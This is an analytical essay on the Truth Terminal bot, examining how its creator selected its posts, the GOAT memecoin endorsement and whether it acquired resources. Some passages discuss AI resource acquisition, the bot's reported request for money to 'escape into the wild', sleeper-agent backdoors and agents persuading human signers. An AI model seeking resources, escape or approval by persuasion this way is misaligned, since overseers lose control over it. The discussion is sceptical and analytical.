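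#### The lab's money

Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research company, got its $500,000 from investors. All Global News names them as the venture capital firms True Ventures and Chaotic Capital, and Scott Moore, a co-founder of the crypto funding platform Gitcoin. Walker also mentions two firms and an independent investor. The company studies how AI systems and human culture affect each other, and it's building Loria, an open-source platform where people and AI agents can talk. According to All Global News, one of the company's research questions is whether filling the internet with friendly bots could keep harmful ones in check, much as good bacteria do in the gut.

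The lab's funding was much smaller than the $37.5 million that All Global News says was in the bot's wallet that month, but the lab could spend its funding immediately without crashing a token's price.

It may also explain who paid the staff. Ayrey already had a chief technology officer and a head of security by the October 2024 hack. If he was keeping his promises not to sell the bot's tokens or his own GOAT, their wages had to come from somewhere else. The lab's investors are an obvious possibility, although All Global News doesn't say when they invested. Andreessen's bitcoin is another, but $50,000 wouldn't have paid two people for long.

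Keeping the lab's money separate from the bot's depends heavily on Ayrey, who runs the lab and helps decide what happens to the bot's money. If the foundation gave the lab a grant or paid its engineers to improve the bot, money that strangers had given to Truth Terminal would support a company with private investors. That wouldn't be improper if he disclosed it, and improving the bot is one of the foundation's declared aims. There's no sign in the coverage that this has happened, but it's the kind of payment the council would most need to examine independently of him.

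### Did the bot pay $1,000 for an image generator?

On the podcast with Horowitz in October 2024, three months after he sent the grant, Andreessen told a story in which the bot set its own terms and itself paid $1,000 in bitcoin to be able to make images. He was still telling it in 2026.

In ChainCatcher's text of that recording, Andreessen says the bot began negotiating with Ayrey as soon as the money arrived. By Andreessen's account, it loved memes but could only write text, so it asked Ayrey to connect it to an image generator and gave him $1,000. He built the connection, and the bot started writing image descriptions and posting the resulting pictures. Andreessen adds that it was already dreaming about what to do with the other $49,000. The a16z page for the episode, posted on 22 October, doesn't mention the payment.

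Ayrey, whom the bot supposedly paid, also controlled the wallet that the money came from. The council didn't exist yet, and Ayrey's posts from October 2024 imply that the bot couldn't make transactions. If the $1,000 was sent, Ayrey almost certainly signed the payment to himself. That would be a reasonable use of the grant, which named him as a recipient, because he had done the work for his own project.

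Still, some of Andreessen's story is probably true. The bot may well have written that it wanted to make pictures and offered to pay, and Ayrey has said that it talked him into things. Walker mentions that it shares artwork, so it must have gained a way to produce images at some point. But without the chat logs, we can't tell whether the model or Ayrey came up with the $1,000 figure, or how many other replies the model produced before he accepted one.

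The $1,000 payment to Ayrey should be easy to check. Bitcoin's ledger records each incoming payment as a separate lump. The owner has to spend each lump whole, and the change goes back to one of his own addresses. If Andreessen's money arrived as one lump of about 0.86 bitcoin, a $1,000 payment at July's price would have split it into about 0.017 bitcoin for Ayrey and 0.84 in change. Andreessen gave no date or transaction number on the podcast, and none of the retellings identifies a matching entry. If no such entry exists, Ayrey may have taken the $1,000 some other way, or the deal may never have gone beyond the chat.

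## How much of what the bot said did Ayrey choose?

The doubt about who set the image tool's price applies to everything Truth Terminal posted. Ayrey says the model wrote the words, and nobody has produced evidence against that. But he also controlled much of what the model read and decided which of its replies went on X, as he has said since July 2024.

We don't know how selective Ayrey was. The account was a fair sample of the model's output if he usually approved the first reply, but not if he usually picked one out of twenty. His description of the GOAT endorsement suggests that picking among replies didn't decide whether the bot said yes, but he wrote the question and chose to publish the answer.

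### The path of a post

A language model only produces text, so Ayrey's software had to turn some of that text into actions. It did this by showing the model an imitation of a computer terminal. On-screen instructions explained that the command "twitter post", followed by a message in quotation marks, would publish the message. They also included an example and showed how to attach an image. A warning in capital letters said that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and told it to "REMEMBER TO RETURN BACK TO TWITTER, ALWAYS". The instructions also described "twitter post" as the model's best friend.

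The model continued this text, often by writing a command of its own. The commands had a fixed format, so the program could easily recognise them, pull out the message and hold it for Ayrey. One such command became a post on 20 October 2024 about a weird dream of being a machine learning model stuck in a loop, which ended with the bot saying it was very grateful to be human.

The instructions pushed the model to keep posting but didn't give it a subject. Subjects came partly from its training and partly from X. Ayrey told Lazar that the model saw a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages. Because direct messages are private, nobody can reconstruct what the model had read before a given post from the public timeline alone.

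By October 2025, the bot was using World Interface, and the terminal may have been an early version of the same program. World Interface lets the model read more than its feed, but Walker reports that the bot still can't tweet without Ayrey's input.

Ayrey's input includes choosing among branches. He told Agnew that he finds "the salient parts", has the model continue from them, and works down into "branches of novelty". This is an established way of writing with language models. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) called the models "multiverse generators" and built a writing tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for exploring many versions of a story. They meant it for collaboration, with the human contributing taste and direction. A person who uses a model this way is a kind of co-author, even if the model writes all of the text.

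Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, an article about building a bot that can prove its independence, says the operator copied and pasted the chosen replies into X by hand. Ayrey talks about "approving" tweets, which sounds more like pressing a button. Either way, nothing went out until he acted. The published post and the replies to it could then become part of what the model read next, so one choice could affect many later posts.

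### Where he could steer

Ayrey had at least seven ways to influence a post.

| Stage | What Ayrey could do | What we know he did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Choose the material | Used his own chats with Claude, in proportions set by a coding error |
| Instructions | Tell the model how to behave | The terminal text told it to keep returning to Twitter |
| Feed | Decide which posts and messages it saw | Showed it a limited stream, and later filtered out some crypto posts |
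| Questions | Ask it something himself | Asked whether it endorsed GOAT |
| Replies | Decide whom it answered | Selected which posts to reply to, according to Lazar |
| Branches | Generate alternatives and follow one | Described doing this to Agnew |
| Veto | Refuse to publish | Blocked racism and other harmful posts |

The crypto filter shows how much Ayrey could change what the bot posted without editing the posts themselves. Pirate Wires reports that he built it after traders swamped the account, and that it reduced the bot's interactions with them. A model that reads fewer posts about coins will write fewer, and to readers it would look as if the bot had lost interest in the subject.

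One way to compare these kinds of influence is to measure them in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely options supplies log₂(n) bits, so a choice from four supplies 2 bits and a choice from twenty supplies about 4.3. The essayist Gwern used this method in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* to estimate how much he had contributed to an AI-generated illustration. He estimated that five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images added less than 20 bits, and that his text prompt of about eight words also added less than 20. By his estimate, a short prompt can contribute about as much as ten rounds of selection.

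By the same method, Ayrey's selections appear to have contributed little of the information in Truth Terminal's posts. Gwern assumes half a bit per character for image prompts, which are very predictable. The bot's jokes were surely less predictable, so a 200-character post contained at least 100 bits. If Ayrey chose it from twenty drafts, he supplied 4.3 of those bits. This fits the ordinary sense in which the model, rather than Ayrey, wrote the jokes.

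But it's a bad way to work out who made a decision. The answer to "Do you endorse this coin?" can be a yes or no, which is only one bit of information. If the model produces one branch that says yes and one that says no, the person who picks between them has made the whole decision, even though the model wrote the answer.

Repeated choices can also change a text a great deal. Suppose the model generates four short continuations, Ayrey picks one, the model generates four more, and so on for ten rounds. He reads only 40 fragments, but there are 4¹⁰ possible paths, or about a million. If the early fragments give him some idea of where each path is heading, he can reach a text that the model would almost never have produced in a single attempt. Picking the best of 40 finished posts gives him far less control. His remark to Agnew about working his way down through branches sounds more like choosing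 fragment by fragment, though he may not have done this for every post.

### What he said about it, and when

Ayrey's descriptions of his role have changed a fair amount. In July 2024, according to Know Your Meme, he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". The "yet" suggests he planned to let the bot post alone at some point.

The bot has the most freedom in Lazar's account from 25 October 2024. It could post anything except racism, which Ayrey filtered out, though he also chose which posts it replied to. Sexual content was allowed and common. In the interview with Agnew, apparently from around the same time, Ayrey is picking branches and looking for novelty. In 2025 he told Pirate Wires that, judging by some of the "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", it would be useful to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma. That October, Walker wrote that if the bot was about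 to post something truly horrible, such as inciting a riot, Ayrey would guide it away by prompting more responses.

The descriptions by Lazar and Agnew differ mainly on whether Ayrey filtered the model's drafts or selected from them. Lazar's is close to filtering, and Agnew's is close to selecting. Suppose 5% of the drafts are racist and Ayrey blocks only those. The public then sees the other 95% in their original proportions. If he instead picks the best of every twenty drafts, the public sees only 5% of the model's output.

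How much Ayrey chooses by asking for another response depends on when he stops. If he takes the first acceptable draft, he is only filtering out horrible ones, but if he keeps going until he gets one he likes, he is choosing among acceptable drafts too. If "prompting" means adding words of his own, he also changes what the model is likely to write.

Walker says the bot often posts dozens of times a day. At 30 posts a day and 20 drafts per post, Ayrey would have had to read 600 drafts every day. That is possible, but he more likely approved routine posts quickly and spent longer on the ones that mattered. If so, he had the most influence over the posts that made the bot famous, and a random sample of its timeline would underestimate that influence.

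His two stated aims also conflict. He told Agnew that he moves towards novelty, but Walker reports that he tries to select the answer that best represents the AI's intent. Suppose that out of twenty drafts, fourteen are about forests, five are about memes and one announces a plan to buy Marc Andreessen. He should publish something about forests if the model's intent means what it writes most often, but the plan to buy Andreessen if he wants novelty. If he chose the most novel draft every time for a year, followers would see a bot with bold and eccentric ambitions, even if only one draft in twenty expressed them.

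#### Claims that there was no human involved

Some academic writing gives Ayrey no role in running the account. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that "independently manages its Twitter account" and its own crypto wallet. Ayrey contradicts both claims. He is the better source because he was there and had little reason to invent a human gatekeeper, since the story of an independent machine made his project more interesting.

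At the height of the GOAT boom, it was easy to find out that a human was choosing the bot's posts. X lets users add corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. One from 20 October 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), describes the bot as semi-autonomous and its content as "curated and posted by its human creator". The note cites news articles, so it isn't independent evidence of how the system worked. On the same day, a typo made traders fear that a human was writing the posts. It arguably mattered just as much that a human was choosing them, which the typo had no bearing on.

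Mitew (2025) gives a more careful account of the bot's independence in *Eldritch Technics*, using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats the ability to act as the product of a network of people and things. On this view, Truth Terminal's apparent autonomy comes from the relations between Ayrey, the training data, other models, the users and the hardware. That describes the posting process well. Ayrey said something similar to Agnew when he wondered whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot that he steers through branches.

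Mitew also credits the bot with "resistance to containment protocols", which is harder to accept. The obvious containment was Ayrey's approval, and there's no known case of the bot posting without it. The bot may have persuaded him to approve some posts, but that is different from bypassing his approval.

### Did every branch endorse GOAT?

Ayrey has given more detail about the endorsement on 10 October 2024 than about any other post. He told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and looked at all its possible answers to see whether it was sure. "Basically in all of the branches it was like 'yep, I endorse this,'" he said, so he approved the tweet.

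If this is accurate, it answers an obvious objection, which is that he could have kept generating replies until one of them endorsed the coin. Suppose each branch has a probability p of endorsing it. The chance that a single branch doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n independent branches does is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of getting at least one endorsement is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model had a 5% chance of producing an endorsement in each branch, Ayrey would have a 64% chance of finding at least one among twenty branches and a 95% chance among sixty. The published post would look the same as one from a model that always endorsed.

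Unanimous branches are much stronger evidence. If each branch has probability p of endorsing the coin, all n branches will endorse it with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. If p were any lower, a unanimous result would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Branches | Chance of at least one endorsement if p is 5% | Lower limit on p if all endorse |
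|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.86 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.95 |

If the model endorsed the coin ten times out of ten, that would suggest it does so at least about three-quarters of the time. Three out of three would be weak evidence, since a model that endorsed the coin only half the time would get the same result one time in eight.

Ayrey didn't say how many branches he looked at, and "several times" could mean three or thirty. He had time to look at many, because twelve minutes passed between his public question and the endorsement, and a model of this size can write a short post in seconds. "Basically in all" also allows for an exception or two. If nine of ten branches endorsed the coin, the lower limit falls from 0.74 to about 0.61, which is still a majority.

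He was also recalling the event a year later. In a post during the boom, which Squiffs quoted, he wrote that all of the bot's branches were promoting coins. This supports his account somewhat, but it also comes from him, and he may have written it after the endorsement, when GOAT holders were already flooding the bot's mentions.

#### What unanimity would leave open

Every branch started from the same text, which included Ayrey's question, the terminal instructions and a feed in which traders were praising the coin. Even a hundred branches out of a hundred would show only how the model responded to that text. The random draws can be independent, so the arithmetic still works, but p depends on both the model and the text. A different question could have produced a very different p.

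A few control questions would have helped. Ayrey could have asked the model whether it endorsed an invented coin with a dull name. If it also said yes to that in every branch, its support for GOAT would mean very little. He could also have asked what it thought of GOAT without mentioning endorsement, or asked the original question without showing it the traders' posts. It's not clear that he did any of this. But asking whether it endorsed or condemned the coin was more balanced than asking only whether it endorsed it, and he checked more than one branch, which he didn't have to do.

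Ayrey's earlier choices could also have produced the later agreement. The bot had probably already praised Goatseus Maximus that day, in posts that Ayrey also approved. To use invented numbers, half the branches might have been enthusiastic at first, and he might have published one of those. Once that post and the excited replies to it were part of the model's input, the share of enthusiastic branches could have risen to 95%, because language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Ayrey would then have found near-total agreement when he asked for an endorsement, partly because of his own earlier selection.

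Ayrey could also choose the wording. Even if the bot answered yes in all twenty branches, he could publish the funniest or most quotable answer. The line about owning your memes may have been typical of the bot's answers or by far the best of them.

Ayrey could also have published nothing, even if the model always answered yes. On the account most favourable to him, he still made its answer public, knowing that people were buying the coin.

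### "I can't cheat"

Ayrey says he is bound by what the model writes. "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet," he told Walker. He compared the bot to a very poorly behaved dog that he had to keep in line. But he said the dog was in a sense walking him, especially once people started giving it money.

Ayrey could publish any branch he liked, or none, so "I can't cheat" is wrong as a description of the software. He presumably means that, as a rule of the artwork, the bot is only interesting if he lets it speak for itself. The bot posted things that embarrassed him, which suggests he took the rule seriously. In July 2024, according to Blockworks, it accused him of having an affair. Someone who was only polishing his own image would probably have picked another branch. But a bot that insults its creator looks independent, which was good for the project.

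Ayrey also makes exceptions to the rule and holds some things back. Few people would object to him blocking racism or incitement, but outsiders need to know what the exceptions are, and he hasn't published a list.

#### The Andreessen suspicion

Blockworks points out that hundreds of people had been pitching tokens to the bot for months, and asks why it gravitated towards Marc Andreessen in particular. "My best guess is that it was nudged by Ayrey," the author writes.

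The comparison with the token sellers is weak. The bot's exchange with Andreessen took place in July, when the account was three weeks old, and most of those months of pitching came later. Andreessen also approached the bot first. He reposted Ayrey's post about the $5 million plan and demanded the bot's freedom, and a reply to a famous investor who had just done that needs no special explanation.

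Still, in a weak sense the guess is almost certainly right. If Ayrey selected which posts the bot replied to, as Lazar reports, he chose to have it reply to Andreessen. He had also publicized the $5 million plan himself, and it would have been strange for him to ignore a billionaire in favor of someone with few followers.

The charge is more serious if Blockworks means that Ayrey prompted the model to ask Andreessen for money, or searched through its branches for a good pitch. There's no direct evidence that he did either, but he had a motive, because the bot's list of needs included a payment to him. By the same arithmetic as in the GOAT case, he would have had a good chance of finding a draft that mentioned paying him even if only one in twenty did. The branches in the GOAT case all agreed, but Ayrey has never said what the other drafts of these replies contained.

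Andreessen's private check doesn't settle the question, because it relied on chat logs that Ayrey sent him. Fabian Stelzer, founder of the AI-agent company Glif, told Walker that the interest in Truth Terminal was like an audience "wanting to suspend their disbelief". If he's right, many followers weren't trying very hard to find out how much of it was Ayrey.

### What would settle it

Researchers have had some success with this problem on a larger scale. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where bots had seemed to be coming to believe together that they were conscious. It traced this apparent belief to agents with clear signs of human involvement. When the agents were left alone, their interactions were shallow. About 94% of their comments were direct replies to a post, with no further back-and-forth, and they returned each other's attention 23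 times less often than people on human social networks.

Truth Terminal has sometimes had long conversations with people on X, which looks more like the human pattern, but humans keep conversations going, and it ran on different software from the Moltbook agents. The larger problem is that there's no period in which Truth Terminal is known to have posted without Ayrey. A study of Moltbook can compare agents that humans were steering with agents they had left alone, but no such comparison is possible for Truth Terminal. The times of its posts might show when Ayrey was awake, but not what he rejected.

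Nous Research and its collaborators tried to remove the need to trust a bot's operator. They cite Truth Terminal as a case where the operator may relay the model's words faithfully but nobody can check. Their own bot, TEE_HEE, ran inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The program locked its makers out of its email and X accounts by changing the passwords to ones it generated inside the chip, where it also created the private key for its Ethereum wallet. The chip then signed a certificate containing a fingerprint of the running code, which anyone could compare with the published version. The bot posted every 30 minutes, and after seven days its makers could get the account back.

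A system like this could show that nobody was picking branches, but its makers would still influence the output by writing the code and choosing the model. TEE_HEE also got its text from a model outside the chip, through a service called OpenRouter, so users had to trust that service. An operator who approves nearly every first draft is doing something quite different from one who writes the lines, so Nous Research goes too far in concluding that an AI without this sort of certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet". But without a certificate or records, outsiders can't tell which kind of operator an AI has.

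The best evidence for Truth Terminal's 2024 posts would be Ayrey's own records, since it's too late to seal those posts inside a chip. The Infinite Backrooms site has at least one transcript that shows the terminal and its instructions, but no log of the GOAT branches or the Andreessen replies is known to be public. A useful log would contain the full text the model was given, every branch it produced, the temperature and other settings, and when Ayrey chose each post. Since he could leave out awkward branches, an independent count would help. If he rented computing from a company that billed by the amount of text generated, its records would show roughly how many drafts the model produced for each post.

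Another test would work even if Ayrey didn't save the branches. If he released the model's weights and the exact text it was given before the endorsement, other people could run it again. With a thousand new branches, they could estimate p to within about three percentage points. They could then remove Ayrey's question, the traders' posts, or the bot's own earlier praise, and see how much p changed each time. They could do the same for the replies to Andreessen. Ayrey would have to decide what to do about the direct messages in the bot's feed, because the senders presumably didn't expect anyone else to read them.

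## Was this a case of an AI acquiring resources?

This was only partly a case of an AI acquiring resources. Truth Terminal asked for money and its posts helped bring money in, but it never controlled any of it, and little was demonstrably spent on things it had asked for. AI safety researchers use "resource acquisition" to mean that a system gains money, computing power or other means it can use for its own ends. By that standard, Ayrey acquired the resources, with the bot's help.

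### Why AI risk arguments expect systems to seek money

Money is useful for almost any goal. Marino and Juels explain why in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025, updated 2026), a position paper that distinguishes terminal goals, which are what a system is ultimately trying to achieve, from instrumental goals, which are steps on the way. Systems with very different terminal goals can converge on the same instrumental ones. For example, a system that is trying to prove theorems needs computers, and one that is trying to grow forests needs land. Money can buy both, so each system has a reason to acquire it even if nobody trained it to value money.

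For this reason, safety evaluators count the ability to acquire resources as a dangerous capability, and some have tested whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet. Because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services, Marino and Juels would treat access to it as a dangerous capability in itself. That seems a bit broad, since a wallet may hold only five dollars, which won't buy much.

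The argument is about systems that plan, but a language model might write "I need funding" because its training text is full of people asking for funding. Ayrey could test which explanation fits Truth Terminal by telling it that somebody has paid for its computing for the next ten years, and that any further donations will go to a stranger. A planner should then drop the subject or ask for something else, while an imitator should keep pitching for as long as the conversation looks like a pitch. The test would take an afternoon, but if Ayrey has run it, he hasn't published the result.

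Without it, the best approach is to break the question into five parts and answer them separately for Andreessen's bitcoin and for the memecoins.

| Question | Andreessen's bitcoin | Gifted memecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bot have a stable aim that money served? | Partly | Partly |
| Did it act to get the money? | Yes, in posts that Ayrey approved | Slightly |
| Did its acts cause the transfers? | Largely | Partly |
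| Did it control the money? | No | No |
| Did it use the money for its own ends? | Perhaps $1,000 of it | No clear case |

### Did it have a stable aim that money served?

Truth Terminal's personality stayed steady, but its goals changed. It wrote about forests, memes, goatse and Ayrey for more than a year. In July 2024, its core goals were fart jokes, poetry and the goatse singularity. These barely overlap with the goals on its website in October 2025, which were about investments, trees and buying Andreessen. Ayrey told Walker that the bot has also claimed to be sentient, a forest, a god and, at times, Ayrey.

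Truth Terminal said its core goals involved fart jokes and poetry, which cost almost nothing, so those goals gave it little reason to raise money. Its July 2024 request for its own processor and more tuning makes more sense, because money can keep a model running and improve it. Wanting these things is a textbook instrumental goal, but science fiction readers would also expect an AI character to ask for them, and Ayrey had trained this one on months of talk about AI consciousness.

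Fabian Stelzer of Glif told Walker that today's AIs don't want anything, and that when they aren't responding to a prompt "they're kind of dead". He's right that nothing happens inside the model between prompts, but a system can be idle between outputs and still have an aim if its outputs push in the same direction. A chess program can sit idle while its opponent thinks, and its moves still all push towards checkmate. Truth Terminal's posts pushed fairly consistently towards spreading the goatse joke, but much less consistently towards money. Between Andreessen's grant and GOAT, the account mostly went back to jokes and preaching, apart from the odd post about launching a token, whereas somebody set on getting rich would have asked another billionaire for money.

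### Did it act to get the money?

In July the bot asked Andreessen for money. Besides listing its needs, it told him, according to Walker, that it would use the grant to start its own money-making operation and to secure "a chance to escape into the wild". It then posted a wallet address. A system that only produces text can do little more to get money than ask for it, give reasons and provide a way to pay.

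Truth Terminal did less in October. A stranger made GOAT, another invited the bot to post a Solana address, and the bot endorsed the coin after a question from Ayrey. The gifts couldn't have arrived without the address, but people already wanted to give before the bot posted it.

Ayrey approved all of these posts, so we don't know how many of the model's drafts asked for money.

### Did its acts cause the transfers?

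Nobody would have sent the bot anything if it had never posted, but that is a weak test of whether it acquired resources, because a giant panda causes donations to a zoo in the same sense.

A better test is whether different words would have produced a different result. In July they probably would have, because Andreessen was reading the replies and enjoying them. A dull bot with the same financial needs would have got nothing. The wording of any particular post mattered less for the memecoins. People hoping to advertise their tokens sent the wallet hundreds of kinds, most of which the bot never mentioned. The bot's posts had built the audience that made the wallet worth advertising in, but the donors would have sent their coins whatever it posted that day.

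### Did it control the money?

This was not a case of an AI acquiring resources, because Ayrey held the keys, later with a council he had picked. Academic papers often get this wrong or leave it out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot managing a cryptocurrency wallet. It cites the BBC profile for this, but according to that profile the bot couldn't post without Ayrey's input. Marino and Juels write that the bot was given a wallet with GOAT in it and raised its value by promotion, but they don't mention Ayrey.

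*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) more accurately describes an agent like Truth Terminal as running on a host, meaning the computer and the people in charge of it, that can "override, impersonate, or selectively disclose its outputs". The paper adds that some developers of other agents have impersonated their agents for financial gain.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that handle money, requires an autonomous financial agent to plan and carry out transactions without a human approving each one. Truth Terminal doesn't meet that definition. It belongs with what the survey calls "co-pilot systems", trading tools that need human confirmation, although it was an unusual one because it expressed wishes and left the judgement to a human.

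The bot influenced Ayrey but did not control him, because his decision would have prevailed if they disagreed. He could have refused a request to spend every token on planting trees, for example, or sold 15 million Fartcoin over the bot's objection.

### Did it use the money for its own ends?

The best candidate for a case of an AI acquiring resources is the image generator that, according to Andreessen, the bot bought from Ayrey for $1,000. If the story is accurate, it's a small but complete example of what the risk arguments describe. But Ayrey was on both sides of the deal and could have given the bot the same tool for free.

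The use that would matter most is paying for its own computing. Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is what it costs to run over the same period, including computing, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose that a server able to run Truth Terminal cost $5 an hour in 2024. That comes to $43,800 a year, so Andreessen's $50,000 would have lasted nearly 14 months, and a small part of the memecoins would have covered several years more.

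Truth Terminal's operator had access to plenty of money for a system of its size, but the bot itself had no means of spending it. On the four-level scale that Qu and colleagues propose, Level 1 agents depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing and payments, and Level 2 begins when an agent can hold and spend its own funds and break even. Truth Terminal was a Level 1 agent with an unusually well-funded sponsor. Its money also came from one lucky season of gifts, which isn't dependable revenue. Qu and colleagues say that most agents of this type rely on memecoins alone, which leaves them exposed if a platform changes its rules.

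### The competing readings

#### The scenario pessimists fear

Ayrey made the boldest claim. In October 2024 he described the affair as exactly what AI pessimists worry about, a highly goal-driven language model that is funny and persuasive enough to get lots of people to act on its behalf and give it resources. He also called it "a shot across the bow", a phrase Lazar quotes with some sympathy.

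The second half of the description is reasonable. People did give things to an address they regarded as the bot's, in large part because of its jokes. "Highly goal-driven" is much harder to support. Ayrey himself told Agnew, apparently at around the same time, that the bot "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", and that people were making a lot of money from the output of what was basically a baby. Such a bot could still get people to give it things, but the pessimists' scenario depends on a system that plans several steps ahead, and by Ayrey's own description this one couldn't.

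#### A warning shot, or a sleeper agent

Others have called the episode a warning shot, meaning a small incident that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. The term is fair if the danger is people's readiness to give money to a chatbot. Some have also called the bot a "sleeper agent", but that label fits badly.

In AI safety, a sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have deliberately built such models, including one that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Sleeper agents are dangerous because ordinary testing won't reveal the bad behaviour if the testers don't know the trigger.

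The case for applying this to Truth Terminal is that it posted for nearly three weeks without mentioning goatse, began to bring up 4chan in early July, mentioned goatse a few days later and then kept mentioning it. But the theme wasn't hidden, since by Ayrey's account his paper on the Goatse Gospel was in the training data. Anyone who knew that would have expected the subject to come up.

The bot's early silence about goatse also has ordinary explanations. Suppose it published ten posts a day for its first 20 days, and each had a 1% chance of mentioning goatse. The chance of no mention in 200 posts is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 3% per post, the chance falls to 0.2%, so a bot that already wrote about goatse often would have been unlikely to go 20 days without a mention unless Ayrey was passing over those drafts. The first mention also came in a reply to someone who had used the word "shitposts",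 which is a natural cue for any model that has learned the meme.

Truth Terminal's later behavior also counts against a trigger. It kept talking about goatse in all sorts of conversations, whereas the coding model went back to writing sound code when the year in the prompt changed back. A proper case for a sleeper agent would require running Truth Terminal on many inputs and showing that the topic is almost absent without some specific cue and common with it.

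#### A story about crypto

In October 2024, sceptics argued that the affair showed a lot about crypto culture but very little about what language models can do. In their account, a stranger made the coin, traders sent some to a bot they found funny, and the price rose, as memecoin prices sometimes do.

The sceptical account is right about GOAT's valuation and about who made the coin, but it doesn't explain the July payment. Andreessen sent his $50,000 in bitcoin three months before GOAT existed, and he could have wired Ayrey dollars for the same reasons. The sceptical account also understates the AI's part in October. Traders cared whether a machine was writing the posts, as their panic over the misspelt word showed. The memecoin market explains why the fortune was so large, but it took a language model with an odd personality to make people give things to this account.

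#### A preview of an AI economy

Lazar accepts that humans were involved throughout, but still thinks we can learn something about the future from the affair. He argues that our institutions evolved to deal with people, and that we're about to fill them with agents that have different strengths and weaknesses. He compares this to an enormous, uncoordinated programme of penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system to find its holes, except that here the people behind the attacks keep the profits. Truth Terminal also leads him to think that AI agents could just as easily be "countercultural edgelords" as the cold calculators economists might have expected, and that the harder problem will be predicting how thousands of them affect one another.

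This forecast has held up fairly well, though Truth Terminal is weak evidence for it because humans made every payment. Lazar's description of Ayrey as the agent's agent is useful but needs qualifying. If you hire an estate agent, you can give instructions, demand an explanation and find another agent if you don't like the answer. Truth Terminal could do none of this with Ayrey, who acted for the bot when he chose to, based on his own interpretation of what it wanted.

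#### A tool for its owners

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, told Walker that the project points to how people will soon use these tools "to convince people to send their owners money". He expects cybercriminals to be among the first. Walker adds that this isn't to suggest Ayrey did anything illegal.

Munger's reading fits the facts about control best. It doesn't require the bot to have aims, and it's right about who ended up with the money. It explains Ayrey's behaviour less well. An owner who only wanted money would have sold in October 2024, when the price was high and nobody could have stopped him, but Ayrey promised to leave the bot's tokens alone and spent months on a legal structure to hold them. A less scrupulous owner could do everything Ayrey did up to that point and then sell.

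### Gifts and a helper, without a key

Truth Terminal's most important result was to gain donors, a custodian, a staff and a planned foundation without ever holding a private key. Ayrey took the obvious precaution of restricting the bot's access to money, but this only limited its spending. Money still came in because the bot was good at attracting it.

Nobody had to be fooled for this to work. Andreessen knew that the request came from a program and that a man in New Zealand would receive the bitcoin. The coin donors knew what they hoped to get in return. Each had a reason to give, whether amusement, dislike of tame chatbots or a wish to see a token rise in price. The persona made a memorable recipient, and a language model can keep up that role all day in hundreds of conversations, which most human fundraisers can't do.

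Marino and Juels worry that AI agents will recruit helpers through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay out automatically when somebody meets a condition. Smart contracts are attractive for this because the helper doesn't need to trust the agent, or even know it is an AI. The worry is reasonable, but Truth Terminal got its help without them. According to Walker, Ayrey asked the bot about its desires and worked to carry them out. He later hired people to help him.

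Marino and Juels recommend a standard safeguard, wallets that need a human signature, and call for research into how an agent might deceive the human into rubber-stamping its requests. But willing approval may be a bigger problem than deception. A person who has lived with an agent for a year, finds it funny and has built a career around it may knowingly sign what it asks for. The signature still protects the money from strangers who try to trick the model, but it protects much less against the agent's own requests when the signatory is this attached to the agent.

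### Did the bot persuade Ayrey?

Ayrey has said the model persuaded him to act on its behalf. If he's right, the model had a kind of indirect control over its resources.

He had several reasons to say so whether or not it was true. A bot that controls its maker is a better artwork than an obedient one. The story also shifts some responsibility for the GOAT endorsement from him to the software. And acting on the bot's output brought him GOAT tokens of his own and, later, investors for his lab.

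His testimony therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that the bot got him to do things he wouldn't otherwise have done. If he would say so 90% of the time when it's true and 70% when it's false, hearing him say it should raise your estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

Actions against Ayrey's own interests would be better evidence. He published posts that embarrassed him, held on to his GOAT while it lost most of its value, and announced a plan to give the bot's fortune to a body he wouldn't fully own. But all of these have other explanations, including ordinary decency, fear of a tax bill and the knowledge that selling would wreck his reputation. No one has identified anything the bot talked Ayrey into that he clearly didn't want to do.

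The bot probably still had some effect on him. He told Agnew that in their early conversations it produced material so disturbingly personal that he expected not to sleep for a week. In the same interview he warned that people who talk to these models often don't realise that they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". The warning applies to him more than to almost anyone, because he had trained Truth Terminal on his own diary-like chats. When he felt persuaded, he may have been hearing a ruder, more confident version of himself recommend things he was already inclined to do. Novelists who say their characters "take over the book" are also describing a real experience, but we still regard the novelists as the authors.

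### Hyperstition

Whether the bot wanted anything may matter less than whether its fictions came true. Shanahan and Singler call the GOAT affair "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself real as it spreads, whereas a superstition is simply a false belief. The word, which they explain as a combination of "hype" and "superstition", comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of philosophers and artists at Warwick University in the 1990s. Nick Land, a founder of the group, defined hyperstition as a cultural feedback loop and said that capitalist economies are especially prone to it because confidence has real effects.

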